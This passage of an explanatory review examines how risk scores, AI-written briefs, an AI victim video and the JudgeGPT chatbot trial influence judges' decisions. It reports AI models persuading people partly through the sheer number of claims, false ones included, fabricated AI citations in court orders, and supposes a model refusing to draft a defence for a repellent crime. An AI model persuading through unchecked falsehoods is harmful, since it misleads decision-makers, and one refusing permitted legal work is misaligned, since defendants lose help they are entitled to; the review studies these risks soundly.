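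The tool changed decisions in both settings. Participants judging defendants became more sensitive to increases in risk, while those judging loans became more cautious at every level of risk. Green and Chen estimated the consequences by simulating decisions about more than 4,000 people and comparing the observed behaviour with that of a hypothetical group whose predictions improved but whose priorities stayed the same. The shift in priorities raised the racial disparity in pretrial detention slightly, by 1.9 per cent, and cut government aid by 8.3 per cent.

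A score can in this way produce a better prediction and a worse decision. Suppose the true chance that Marsh will miss court or be arrested again is 30 per cent. His judge thinks it equally bad to release someone who then fails and to jail someone who would have behaved, and for simplicity she sees no harm in jailing a person who would have failed. She should then detain only if

risk × harm of a failed release > (1 − risk) × harm of needless jail

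Without the tool, the judge guesses that the defendant's risk is 45 per cent. She treats a failed release and needless jail as equally harmful, with each set at 1, so the expected harm is 0.45 for release and 0.55 for detention, and she releases him. With the tool, she sees the correct figure of 30 per cent, but seeing the number also makes her give risk more weight, and she now acts as if a failed release were three times as bad as needless jail. The expected harm becomes 0.9 for release and 0.7 for detention, so she detains him. Her estimate is 15 points more accurate, but by her original values, the expected harm of her decision has risen from 0.3 to 0.7.

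That decision is worse only if her original values were sound. A county that considers its judges careless about public safety might welcome the change. Green and Chen object that nobody would have voted for it or even discussed it, whereas a county that wants stricter decisions can write a stricter framework and defend it in public.

The measurement has a weakness, because the model relies on an average of other people's estimates. Suppose that without a score, people's estimates of one defendant's risk range from 10 to 70 per cent and average 40, and that everyone detains above 50. Some people will detain him, but nobody will if the score draws all the estimates close to 40. For a defendant whose average is 60, a score that draws the estimates close to 60 leads people who would have released him to detain him. Detention then rises more steeply with average perceived risk even though no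 one's priorities have changed. This could explain part of the result for defendants, but it does not easily explain the general caution in the loans setting. The predictors and deciders may also have perceived risk differently, because only the predictors earned a bonus for accuracy.

According to Government Technology's press account, *Risk Assessment Algorithms Can Unfairly Impact Court Decisions*, the research suggests that algorithms may alter judges' priorities without their awareness, although no judges took part in the experiment. The field studies of the PSA did not measure this effect, but the experiment gives a reason to look for it in court.

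### Do people use scores evenly?

A person reading a tool's scores may treat two people differently even when they have the same record and the same score. In June 2018, Green and Chen asked 554 lay participants to predict whether US felony defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial (*Disparate Interactions*, 2019). Each participant read 25 profiles that included the defendant's race, which the tool's formula did not use.

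Seeing the score helped, but the participants remained less accurate than the tool alone. They wrongly gave a risk above 50 per cent to 17.7 per cent of the defendants without the score and to 14.8 per cent with it, compared with 10.1 per cent for the tool.<br>

These rates count only defendants who stayed out of trouble and came to court. The most confident participants tended to make the worst predictions, and their opinions of the tool's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy on the cases they saw.

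The score's influence also varied with race. Green and Chen compared the average prediction for each defendant with and without the score, using much the same measure of influence as above.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Influence when the score was higher than people's unaided prediction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Influence when the score was lower | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |
| Participant predicted a higher risk than the score | 30.0% | 22.0% |
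| Participant predicted a lower risk than the score | 29.2% | 37.2% |

Lower scores therefore influenced predictions about equally for Black and white defendants, while higher scores had about a quarter more influence on predictions for Black defendants (p = 0.02). The difference is modest in percentage points. Higher scores raised the average prediction by 7.5 points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, and this gap was not statistically significant on the main test.

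Part of the cause may be double counting. Green and Chen found that race had no significant effect on departures from the score once they took other facts into account. Participants went above the score for defendants with more arrests and convictions or a missed court date, even though the tool had already counted these. Black defendants in the data had more of them on average. A judge would make the same mistake by raising the risk estimate for Marsh's missed hearing when the score already includes it.

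Green and Chen ran a larger experiment in March 2019, reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, to see whether presenting the score differently would help. The pretrial part had 1,156 participants. Some saw only the defendant's profile, and others also saw the score. Other groups received the score as a pre-filled answer, made their own prediction before seeing it, read an explanation of which facts had raised or lowered it, or learned after each prediction what the defendant had done.

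Predicting first gave the best accuracy, and every version except the one with feedback reliably improved on having no tool. But in every version, participants failed to rely on the tool more when it performed well and less when it performed badly, and racial bias in their use of it persisted. The feedback result addresses an objection to the first experiment, that people could hardly have known how well the tool was doing because they never learned the outcomes. Some participants here did learn them, and still could not judge its accuracy. Forty cases may be too few to learn from, though, since a defendant with a 30 per cent risk who stays out of trouble doesn't prove the score wrong.

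The racial finding needs independent confirmation. Fogliato and colleagues looked for the same effect and did not find it. Unlike the original study, theirs used a tool that included race as an input, to avoid overstating the risk of rearrest for white offenders, and drew its cases from people already sentenced. Either difference might explain the conflicting results, or the original effect might be weaker than it first appeared.

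An experiment with judges also found evidence of uneven use. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), in *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, gave 340 US judges with sentencing experience a written case and asked them to choose probation, jail or prison. Each judge read one of four versions, which differed only in whether the defendant was relatively poor or relatively affluent and whether the case file included risk assessment information.

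The same risk information made judges less likely to incarcerate the affluent defendant and more likely to incarcerate the poor one. The judges' sex, race, politics and jurisdiction did not explain the difference. Skeem and colleagues suggest that poverty can make a person seem less to blame for a past crime, since someone with few choices may deserve some sympathy, but also more likely to commit another. Risk information may have led the judges to think about the future crime.

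This is the most direct evidence here about people who actually pass sentence. However, the researchers had tentatively expected no such interaction, and an unexpected result from one hypothetical case needs repeating before it informs policy. Green and Chen add that the design can't show whether the judges gave risk more weight or only revised their estimates of it. The distinction may matter little to the poor defendant, who is more likely to go to prison either way, but a court that wanted to correct the problem would need to know. If judges gave risk more weight, they would need guidance about the purposes of sentencing, whereas if they revised their estimates, they would need better information about what poverty predicts.

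### When a judge feels obliged to follow the tool

Some influence may be unrelated to numbers or priorities. Yacoby, Green and colleagues interviewed eight sitting state judges for *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022). Four were from a Mountain state and four from the Southwest, all in districts that used the PSA, and they had 3 to 26.5 years on the bench. In video calls of about an hour, the judges talked through their reasoning as they set release conditions for invented defendants based on real Iowa cases.

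One judge reported having been "asked to defer to the PSA" because the programme was a pilot and people wanted to see how well it worked. The judge often did so, even when the recommended conditions seemed a lot to ask of the defendant. But one of the researchers, who had attended the training, remembered the trainers telling judges that they kept full discretion, but that nobody could evaluate the tool if they never followed its recommendations.

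A conscientious judge could easily take that as an instruction. The result is still undue influence in the sense used here, because the judge imposed conditions on people to help an evaluation instead of following their own view of what the case required. It could also spoil the evaluation. If judges agree with the tool because they think it will help the study, a high rate of agreement partly measures their cooperation.

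One interview can't show how common the belief is, and the other judges described different habits. One claimed never to look at the recommendations in court and considered the PSA invalid for domestic violence cases. Another accepted the recommendation when it was at either extreme and examined the individual risk factors when it fell in the middle. A third tended to follow a recommendation that was close to the judge's own view, for the sake of consistency. A fourth objected that a young man with no record had scored 2 for new criminal activity when he faced only one charge. The score predicts a future arrest and doesn't count current charges, so this judge had misread an instrument the court used regularly.

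Yacoby and colleagues also tested a possible remedy, the counterfactual explanation, which shows how a small change in the facts would alter the tool's output. For Marsh, it might read, "With one fewer missed hearing, the recommendation would be release without supervision." A judge could then see that the recommendation depends on a single missed hearing and ask why Marsh missed it.

All eight judges at first mistook the hypothetical facts for real ones. After the researchers corrected them, they generally ignored the explanations, reasoning that they had to decide about the actual defendant. The second group of four received a fuller presentation beforehand, and nearly all could explain the idea back to the researchers, but they behaved the same way when they reached the cases. Only one judge described a use for the explanations, which was to question the tool if a minor change in the facts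 changed its recommendation a lot.

The first mistake is more alarming because a judge who reads "one more conviction would change the recommendation" as meaning that the defendant has another conviction might jail someone for a crime that never happened. The judges' confusion may have come partly from the layout, which put milder and stricter alternatives side by side, and an interactive version might work better. But the study does not support the idea that a court can correct over-reliance on a score just by attaching an explanation to it.

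Judges' accounts of their own reasoning also need some caution, since judges may want to protect their reputation for independence. But people can partly recognize when they have been influenced. In Green and Chen's 2018 experiment, participants who were more influenced by the score generally reported relying on it more. Self-reports are therefore useful for comparing people, but they don't show how much any one person understates the effect.

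### What a vignette leaves out

Most of the people in these experiments were not judges and had little reason to spend long on a case. Fogliato and colleagues' participants spent a median of ten seconds on each assessment. About 900 of the 1,438 people who tried the survey had already failed a check that they were reading the descriptions. Judges have legal training and usually have more facts, though Green and Chen note that real bail decisions often take only a few minutes. They also cite research in which judges show many of the same biases as lay people. Fogliato and colleagues expect judges would make broadly similar predictions in an experiment like theirs, but doubt that this would reveal much about judges' decisions.

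In these experiments, nobody went to jail because of an answer or faced press criticism for releasing the wrong person. This could bias the results in either direction. A judge may examine a doubtful score more carefully when a real defendant is in the room, in which case the experiments would overstate the score's influence. But if judges follow recommendations because they fear blame, as Albright argues from the Kentucky data, an experiment without blame will understate that influence.

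The vignettes also didn't include a lawyer who could challenge the score. In court, Marsh's lawyer can produce the hospital record that explains his missed hearing, and the judge can ask questions about it. The lay participants had a few recorded facts, most of which the tool had already used, and nothing that contradicted its prediction. Their behaviour can show how much weight people give a score when they have little other information, but not whether a judge would keep following it after a lawyer had shown that it was wrong.

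## Can an argument written by AI persuade a judge more than it should?

Unlike a risk score, a prosecutor's brief is meant to persuade the judge. To test whether a language model makes a brief too persuasive, researchers would have to give sitting judges the same case with a brief written by either a lawyer or a model, use the same facts and precedents in both briefs, and compare the rulings. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

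The closest legal studies don't test human judges. *BriefMe* (2025), a set of tasks for testing how well AI helps with legal briefs, uses a second language model to grade the arguments from 1 to 5. Suttle and Lillis had two advocates compete to persuade a language model, so their study is relevant to judges who ask a model for advice rather than to judges who read a brief. The best evidence on how AI arguments affect people comes from studies of politics and fundraising.

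### AI against trained debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four online experiments with 6,923 people, run from October 2025 to May 2026. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They talked either to a person or to one of several leading language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and didn't know which. A comparison group chatted with a model about a neutral subject.

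The researchers gave the human debaters a good deal of help. All 56 had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
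|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The last lead comes from a separate estimate, so the final row adds up to slightly more than the others.)

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a professional canvasser. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

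The AI's advantage came largely from the amount it wrote. Debaters averaged 54 words a reply and took about a minute and a half, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

Claims could persuade without being true. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75 per cent for the number of accurate claims. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods, since their sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were wrong. These are correlations, but they are a reason to worry about undue influence in court. If a judge responded in the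 same way, a brief could become more persuasive by making more claims, even if some were false.

### From a chat window to a courtroom

The most obvious difference between a judge and these participants is that a judge hears both sides. Suppose the judge in Daniel Marsh's case initially rates the argument for detaining him at 46 out of 100 and will detain him above 50. Suppose a skilled human advocate moves her 8 points and an AI moves her 13, roughly as in the experiments. If both lawyers write their own arguments, the effects cancel out and she releases him. If only the prosecutor uses AI, she ends at 51 and detains him. If both use it, the effects cancel out again and she releases him. The extra five points would not change the decision of a judge who starts at 30, so the danger is greatest in close cases where only one side uses AI. This calculation assumes that the effects of opposing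 arguments add up, which the experiments did not test because each participant heard only one side.

Lawyers also have more time than the debaters, who had to compose each message during the conversation and could not paste in prepared text. A prosecutor can spend days on a brief, and many courts limit its length. The version of the AI limited to human-length messages is therefore probably the better guide to persuasion in court, and it did no better than the coached debaters. If so, a language model gives a prosecutor's office the work of a very good advocate at almost no cost, but its arguments are no more persuasive than the best human ones.

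Legal training may help a judge resist AI-written arguments, but perhaps only partly. In the experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. A judge is also used to advocates and can ask the other lawyer whether a claim is true. Bail hearings often leave only a few minutes for such questions, so an unchecked claim may be accepted more easily there than in a sentencing hearing with written submissions from both sides.

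A judge who must give written reasons has to identify which arguments she accepted, and a higher court can then examine them. But a fluent brief gives her ready-made reasons, so if she is short of time, she may repeat the prosecutor's account without noticing how little she has added. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That would be little help to Marsh, whose judge would decide before the effect had time to fade.

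### When readers believe that AI wrote it

The participants in those experiments did not know when they were talking to a machine. A judge will sometimes know that AI wrote an argument, and may then trust it less. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), Harasta, Novotná and Savelka asked 75 lawyers and law students to assess legal documents for correctness and language quality. The participants clearly preferred documents they believed a person had written, although most expected software to generate such documents in future.

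This evidence dates from when ChatGPT was still new to most lawyers, and rating a document is different from deciding a case. Lay people may also react differently. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) found that they favoured a language model's legal advice even though they could tell it from a lawyer's. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which labelling persuasive messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive.

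If judges do share the lawyers' distrust, they could be unfair in a different way. Harasta and colleagues give the example of a judge who denies a rightful claim because the document seems less persuasive once the judge knows AI wrote it. A rule that makes lawyers disclose their use of AI would help judges check briefs, but it could also harm a defendant whose argument is sound.

### The Pelkey video

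An Arizona case shows how a court dealt with AI-made material that had impressed a judge. Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey at a stoplight in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, in November 2021. CBS News reports in *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video* that Pelkey was 37 and unarmed, and had left his truck to walk towards Horcasitas's vehicle. A jury rejected Horcasitas's claim of self-defence and convicted him of manslaughter.

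At the sentencing hearing on 1 May 2025, ten people spoke on Pelkey's behalf, and nearly 50 had sent written statements, according to Martinson (2025), in *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements*. The family then played a video in which an AI likeness of Pelkey spoke to the court in an imitation of his voice. His sister, Stacey Wales, had written the script. The video began by stating that this was a version of Pelkey made with AI, and it included some genuine footage. The likeness told Horcasitas that the two men could probably have been friends in another life, and said it believed in forgiveness. It did not ask for a particular sentence, according to AP's *Sentence tossed in Arizona case where deceased victim was depicted speaking*.

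Judge Todd Lang responded, "I loved that AI," according to Good Morning America. He called the forgiveness genuine and said it reflected the character he had heard about that day. He then sentenced Horcasitas to 10.5 years for manslaughter. The prosecution had asked for nine years, according to KJZZ's *AI video of his victim played during trial* (2026), or 9.5, according to a CNN story carried by KVIA. The defence had asked for seven, according to the website Bot Mutiny's summary of the later appeal ruling, *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026).

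The defence lawyer, Jason Lamm, told ABC News that nobody had warned him about the video. Lawyers for the family later argued that Arizona law does not require victims to disclose their statements in advance. At the hearing, Lamm argued that Pelkey had started the confrontation and that the judge had heard a "kinder, more gentle" version of him, but he did not formally object to the video. Horcasitas filed a notice of appeal the same day. Because Lamm had not formally objected, the appeal judges looked only for fundamental error, as Brown (2026) explains in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair*.

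On 30 September 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence and ordered a new hearing. A sentencing judge may consider more kinds of information than a jury, but the information must still be reasonably reliable, according to ABC15's *Arizona appeals court throws out sentence*. The court accepted the genuine footage but rejected the AI portions because they presented Wales's beliefs about her brother as his own words. The state and the family had argued that the video was clearly credited to Wales, as Mealey's reported in *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026), but the judges did not think a disclaimer could solve the problem. Prosecutors have appealed to the Arizona Supreme Court.

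*Should a Killer's Victim Be Able to "Speak" at a Sentencing* (2025), posted on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy soon after the hearing, makes a respectable case for allowing such videos. Courts already admit photographs and video montages of people who have died, the post points out, and an AI statement is another way to remind the judge that the victim was a unique person. But a photograph records something that happened, and nobody knows whether Pelkey would have forgiven the man who shot him. If Wales had told the judge she believed her brother would have, the defence could have replied that she was guessing. That reply is much harder to make when the forgiveness is delivered in a video with Pelkey's face and voice.

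The case is only indirect evidence about AI-written arguments, because a person wrote the entire script and the software delivered it.

### Did the video lengthen the sentence?

The appeal court was sure that the video had played a role, but acknowledged that the record did not show exactly how it had affected the sentence. The court had to decide whether the hearing was fair, so it did not need to work out what Lang would have done without the video. The case therefore does not prove that AI added a year or more to a prison term.

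There are good reasons to doubt it. The 10.5-year term was the presumptive sentence, the law's default for the offence. Bot Mutiny adds that it was also the longest available, because the state had alleged no aggravating factors. Pelkey's family had asked for the maximum, and Lang had dozens of other statements about the loss. He might well have imposed the default term after any hearing of this kind.

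The content of the video makes its effect even harder to identify. Its message was forgiveness, and Lang remarked that he had not heard Pelkey ask for the maximum. A judge who followed that message would have shortened the sentence. Lang's remarks fit two explanations for the sentence he gave. Seeing Pelkey appear alive may have made his death seem worse, and this may have outweighed the plea for forgiveness. Or Lang may have settled on 10.5 years before the hearing and praised the video out of kindness to the family.

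A second conviction also complicates the comparison with the prosecution's request. Horcasitas was convicted of endangerment because one of his shots hit another vehicle. KVIA gives a total of 12.5 years for the two offences, which should be compared with the prosecutors' request for both. If they asked for a longer term for endangerment than Lang gave, he could have been harsher than they were on the other charge but not overall.

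An experiment could separate the effect of the AI likeness from the effect of the words. Researchers would give many judges the same file and randomly assign them to watch the video, watch Wales read the same script as herself, or see neither. Comparing the first two groups would isolate the likeness, and comparing the last two would isolate the words. The likeness may add less than the appeal court supposed, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text in political messages. Political messages are poor evidence, though, of how judges respond to a dead man speaking to his killer.

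The new hearing will not show whether the video affected the original sentence either. In *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, Gault (2026) reports that Lang would impose the new sentence and that Wales is prepared to read the script aloud. If Lang chose 10.5 years again, the video might have made no difference the first time, or he might still have it in mind. A shorter sentence might reflect the higher court's criticism.

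### Can a judge disregard what he has seen?

Courts often assume that judges can put improper material out of their minds. An expert quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) said we should assume an experienced judge can separate the Pelkey video's emotion from its message.

Experiments suggest that US judges cannot always disregard information they are not allowed to use. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) reports how judges decided hypothetical cases. Some of the judges also learned something they were legally barred from considering, such as a privileged conversation between a lawyer and a client. This information often affected their decisions, even when they had just ruled it inadmissible themselves. However, the judges did ignore a confession that police had obtained in violation of the right to a lawyer, and the result of a search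 did not affect whether they thought the police had been justified in making it.

These experiments long predate generative AI, and none of the forbidden information was a video or a polished brief. But they suggest that the timing of an objection matters. If the defence sees an AI-made exhibit before the hearing, it can ask the judge to decide whether to admit it from a written description. Once the judge has watched it, excluding it may not undo its influence, and bringing in a different judge may be the surer remedy. The problem is harder with an argument, because a judge must read a brief to decide whether it is any good.

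### Who gains from cheap advocacy?

The burglary case against Marsh is small, and in the past a busy prosecutor might have asked for detention in two sentences. With a language model, the prosecutor's office can file three well-organized pages about him and about every other defendant that morning. His lawyer then has to check each claim, which takes much longer than generating it. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that persuasive AI could strengthen those who already have the most resources, because they can get and use the best systems. Even if both sides had equal access, the companies that build the models could still decide which positions the models will argue. A model that readily drafted arguments for detention but refused to draft a defence for someone accused of a repellent crime would favour the prosecution.

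The opposing argument is that AI could assist the many defendants who have very little help now. Harasta and colleagues expect generated documents to lower the cost of legal services and widen access to justice. Hackenburg and colleagues also accept that cheap persuasion could help small groups compete with richer rivals. Their figures lend this some support. The AI beat ordinary people by 8.2 points and elite debaters by 4.6, so ordinary people would have gained more by letting it write for them. In court, a defendant without a lawyer might likewise gain more from a language model than an experienced prosecutor would.

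That advantage could easily disappear if nobody checks the result. According to News From The States, an Arizona appeals court has ruled that people who represent themselves can face sanctions, as lawyers can, for citing precedents that AI invented, even if they meant no deception. Prosecutors can file false citations too, but they have colleagues and legal databases to catch them, while a defendant in a cell may have neither. Judges may also discount an unedited draft if they recognize its generic prose, which a large office has staff to rewrite.

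Cheap AI probably narrows the gap in writing quality more than the gap in legal help. Marsh's best argument for release is the hospital record that explains his missed hearing. A language model can turn that record into a clear paragraph in seconds, but somebody first has to ask Marsh where he was that day, get the record and bring it to court. If a county treats the software as a reason to give each public defender more clients, defenders could have less time to gather such evidence, and defendants could end up with weaker cases even though their briefs are better written.

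## What happens when judges use generative AI themselves?

A judge can ask a chatbot about bail law or have it write a first draft of an order without the lawyers seeing the answer. The largest study of this practice is a field experiment in Pakistan, which tracked how judges used an AI assistant and how many cases their courts resolved. Other researchers have asked language models to decide cases. Those tests show what advice a judge might get, but they don't measure whether she would follow it.

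### How common is it?

Judges may start using generative AI even when nobody provides it to them. At the start of the experiment in *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), only about 25 per cent of the Pakistani trial judges surveyed were familiar with language models such as ChatGPT. In a later survey, 55 per cent of the judges who had received no AI tool from the researchers reported using AI in their judicial work at least once or twice a week. Detection software attributed about 15 per cent of the text in that group's opinions to AI.

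These judges had volunteered for a course on technology and law, so they were probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues, and the figures are weak evidence about other countries. Some governments now plan to supply judges with AI tools. According to Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”*, the Lord Chancellor, David Lammy, has announced AI legal assistants for judges in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales.

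### The JudgeGPT trial

JudgeGPT is a chatbot that Mehmood and colleagues built with Pakistan's Federal Judicial Academy, which trains the country's judges. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. When a judge types a question, software searches about 129,000 Pakistani opinions and statutes for matching keywords and adds the ten highest-ranked passages to the question. The model then writes an answer with footnotes to those passages, and it is instructed to cite only the cases it has received. This should make invented precedents rarer and easier to catch. But a real precedent may not support the answer, and a keyword search can miss a relevant case that uses different words.

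The trial covered 1,559 judges from 118 district courts, about half of Pakistan's trial judges. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups, and every judge took a six-lecture online course. The targeted course taught judges to use JudgeGPT for research, summaries and drafting, and to check its answers against the sources. The general course covered technology and law but did not teach the tool.

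| | JudgeGPT and targeted course | JudgeGPT and general course | General course only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 1,197 | 180 | 182 |
| Start of training | March 2024, September 2024 or February 2025 | February 2025 | February 2025 |
| Extra logins per judge, compared with the last group | 56 | 10 | – |
| Extra prompts per judge, compared with the last group | 212 | 25 | – |

Many judges in the targeted group had the tool for longer, so it is fairer to compare the groups after the same number of weeks of access. By week 40, judges with targeted training had sent more than 200 prompts each and the others fewer than 50, the fourfold difference that Mehmood and colleagues report. Some of the extra prompts were homework, because the targeted course set five assignments that required AI. But the gap kept widening long after the lectures ended, so homework can't explain all of it.

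Interest still faded. In March 2025, during the last courses, 692 people logged in at least once. In May 2026, only 234 did, about 15 per cent of account holders.

The researchers built JudgeGPT, the tool they were testing, and Ash taught the courses in all three groups. They declare no competing financial interests and registered the design in advance, but they had a professional stake in the tool's success. Judges also had reasons to please them, because successful participants received a certificate from ETH Zurich and the most engaged 1 per cent could expect an invitation to a symposium there. These incentives applied to all three groups, which limits the bias in comparisons between them. An independent team should still repeat the study before other courts rely on it.

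### Did courts resolve more cases?

Pakistan publishes the number of resolved cases by district and not by judge. Mehmood and colleagues therefore compared districts according to the share of their judges who were assigned to JudgeGPT and the targeted course in March 2024. For that year, they estimate:

extra cases resolved = 9,239 × share of the district's judges in that group

In the median district the share was about 20 per cent, which gives 1,848 extra cases, or 6.3 per cent of the 29,200 cases a district resolves in an average year. The estimate stayed positive when the researchers left out one region at a time.

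This figure doesn't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the training, because the court data end in December 2024 and neither of the other two groups started until February 2025. The result therefore applies to the software and training together, and a court that bought only the software could not expect the same.

The comparison between districts is also less reliable than the one between judges. The volunteers who started in March 2024 were chosen at random, but the number of judges who volunteered in each district was not random. A district with a modernizing chief judge might have had many volunteers and also cleared cases faster for other reasons. Districts with high and low shares looked similar beforehand, but much changed in 2024, when the number of cases closed nationally rose by half.

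The size of the effect is hard to believe. If a fifth of the judges raised the whole district's output by 6.3 per cent, they must have resolved about 32 per cent more cases each, on average, unless they also made their colleagues faster. Yet judges with targeted training logged in only about three times a fortnight over the first 40 weeks. They also reported no significant change in the hours they spent on legal research or administration, which a time-saving tool ought to have reduced.

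A table of summary statistics adds to the doubt because it gives 48 as the highest share of trained judges in any district, although a share can't exceed 1. This may be only a mistake in the table, but if the calculation used the wrong number of judges for some districts, a few extreme values could have distorted the result. When Mehmood and colleagues used the logarithm of the number of trained judges instead of their share, they again found more resolved cases, but with much greater uncertainty. The trial is strong evidence that training gets judges to use a tool, but weaker evidence that the tool speeds up courts.

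### Did the decisions get worse?

A court can resolve more cases by deciding them carelessly, so Mehmood and colleagues looked at appeals. Where the share of trained judges was 20 percentage points higher, appeals per 1,000 resolved cases were less than 1 per cent lower. The decline isn't statistically significant under the strictest corrections, but there was no sign of an increase.

This result is weak evidence about criminal justice. The average district had 460 civil appeals a year and only 10 criminal ones, so criminal appeals could have doubled without changing the total much. The researchers also counted resolved civil and criminal cases separately and found increases in both, though the criminal estimate is only weakly significant. The number of criminal cases closed nationally also rose by about 80 per cent in 2024, so AI was not the main change in those courts. Judges who handle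 criminal cases used JudgeGPT about as much as those who handle civil ones, but the trial doesn't show whether their bail decisions, verdicts or sentences became better or worse.

Even with more criminal cases, appeal rates would be a poor measure of whether decisions are correct. People appeal when they can afford to and think they might win, and fluent reasons may discourage them from appealing a wrong decision. If Daniel Marsh's judge wrongly keeps him in jail for three weeks, he may be released before a court can hear his appeal. Appeals also take time, so some from the extra 2024 cases would come after the data end. Reversal rates in higher courts would be more informative, but Mehmood and colleagues expect to wait several years for them.

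The researchers also had GPT-5-mini, a small language model, compare opinions that the same judge had written before and after the training, without being told which came first. It rated the later opinion as better in about 59 per cent of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training, and in 42 per cent for judges without the tool. The sample was only 259 judges, and one of the paper's tests can't rule out that the tool had no effect. Two Pakistani lawyers checked 90 of the pairs and agreed with the model about 71 per cent of the time and with each other 73 per cent of the time.

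The model is therefore a reasonable substitute for a lawyer reading the same two documents. But neither had the case file, so they could tell whether an opinion was clear and well argued, but not whether it left out a witness or got a date wrong. Judges also submitted the opinions as part of their coursework, so they may have chosen their better ones. A tool that improves prose should get good marks for writing, and those marks don't show that the cases were decided correctly.

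### What did judges ask it?

The trial's chat logs are its most useful evidence on undue influence. On average, about 40 per cent of a judge's conversations were general legal questions, such as what a procedure requires. Another 17 per cent were requests to edit the judge's own text, 15 per cent were requests for new text, and 12 per cent were searches for statutes or precedents. In about 8 per cent, the judge described a particular case and asked how to decide it.

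Mehmood and colleagues also classified conversations by how much of the thinking the judge delegated to the tool. In about 18 per cent, the judge asked it to choose the outcome, supply the reasoning or write the decision, with little guidance beyond the facts. In one of these, the judge asked whether a man was entitled to bail in a smuggling case after the investigating officer had added his name.

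The paper concludes that judges don't appear to use JudgeGPT as an autonomous decision-maker. Most of the conversations fit that conclusion, but 18 per cent is a lot for a task that belongs to the judge. If the same share held across the roughly 135,000 conversations the tool had recorded by May 2026, it would come to more than 20,000.

The researchers classified only the judges' prompts, without the tool's answers, and didn't match conversations to the final orders. They can therefore show that judges asked for decisions but not how often they adopted them. A judge who has already decided to grant bail may ask the question to test her own view, and she may ignore the reply. Researchers could test how far rulings follow AI advice by giving judges the same mock bail file, with advice that favours release for some judges and detention for others.

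Compared with the general course, targeted training led judges to use AI more for editing and summaries and less for open legal questions. This is probably an improvement, because a judge can check an edited paragraph against her own draft, whereas an answer to an open question may contain a hallucination that she has no reason to suspect. Summaries are still risky, because if the tool leaves the hospital record out of a summary of Marsh's file, the judge will find out only by reading the file herself.

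### When the error is in the judge's own order

In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders that contained errors produced with generative AI. Both explained the errors in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley released that October. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against the policy of his chambers. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both judges said their orders went out before going through the usual review.

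Both cases were civil, but criminal courts rely on clerks and interns too. These judges had not chosen to consult a chatbot, so asking a judge whether she uses AI won't reveal all the AI-generated text that reaches her. Lawyers in the two cases noticed the problems because a false quotation is easy to check against the original. A draft that cited real cases but gave too little weight to one side's best argument would have been much harder to notice.

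### Can a lawyer persuade the judge's AI?

The parties' briefs can sway an AI research assistant that reads them. Suttle and Lillis measured how much, using 15 split appeal decisions, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They chose split decisions because competent lawyers can disagree about the answer, which leaves the most room for persuasion.

Four language models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) wrote arguments for both sides of every case. These models or others then acted as the judge. Each judge received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each party, always written by two different models, and had to name the winner. The researchers tested 20 judge set-ups in about 24,000 trials and randomly varied which model argued which side.

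Because of that random assignment, two advocates should each win about half their contests if the quality of the argument makes no difference. Suttle and Lillis measure the departure from an even split:

persuadability = |wins of advocate A − wins of advocate B| ÷ (2 × number of contests)

If A wins 75 contests in 100 and B wins 25, the score is 50 ÷ 200, or 0.25. A score of zero means an even split, and 0.5 means one advocate always wins.

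Every judge model was persuadable to some degree. The stronger advocate won between 58 and 71 per cent of contests on average, depending on the model. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63 and just over 90 per cent. The large commercial models were generally less easily persuaded than DeepSeek's chat model, which produced the highest figure.

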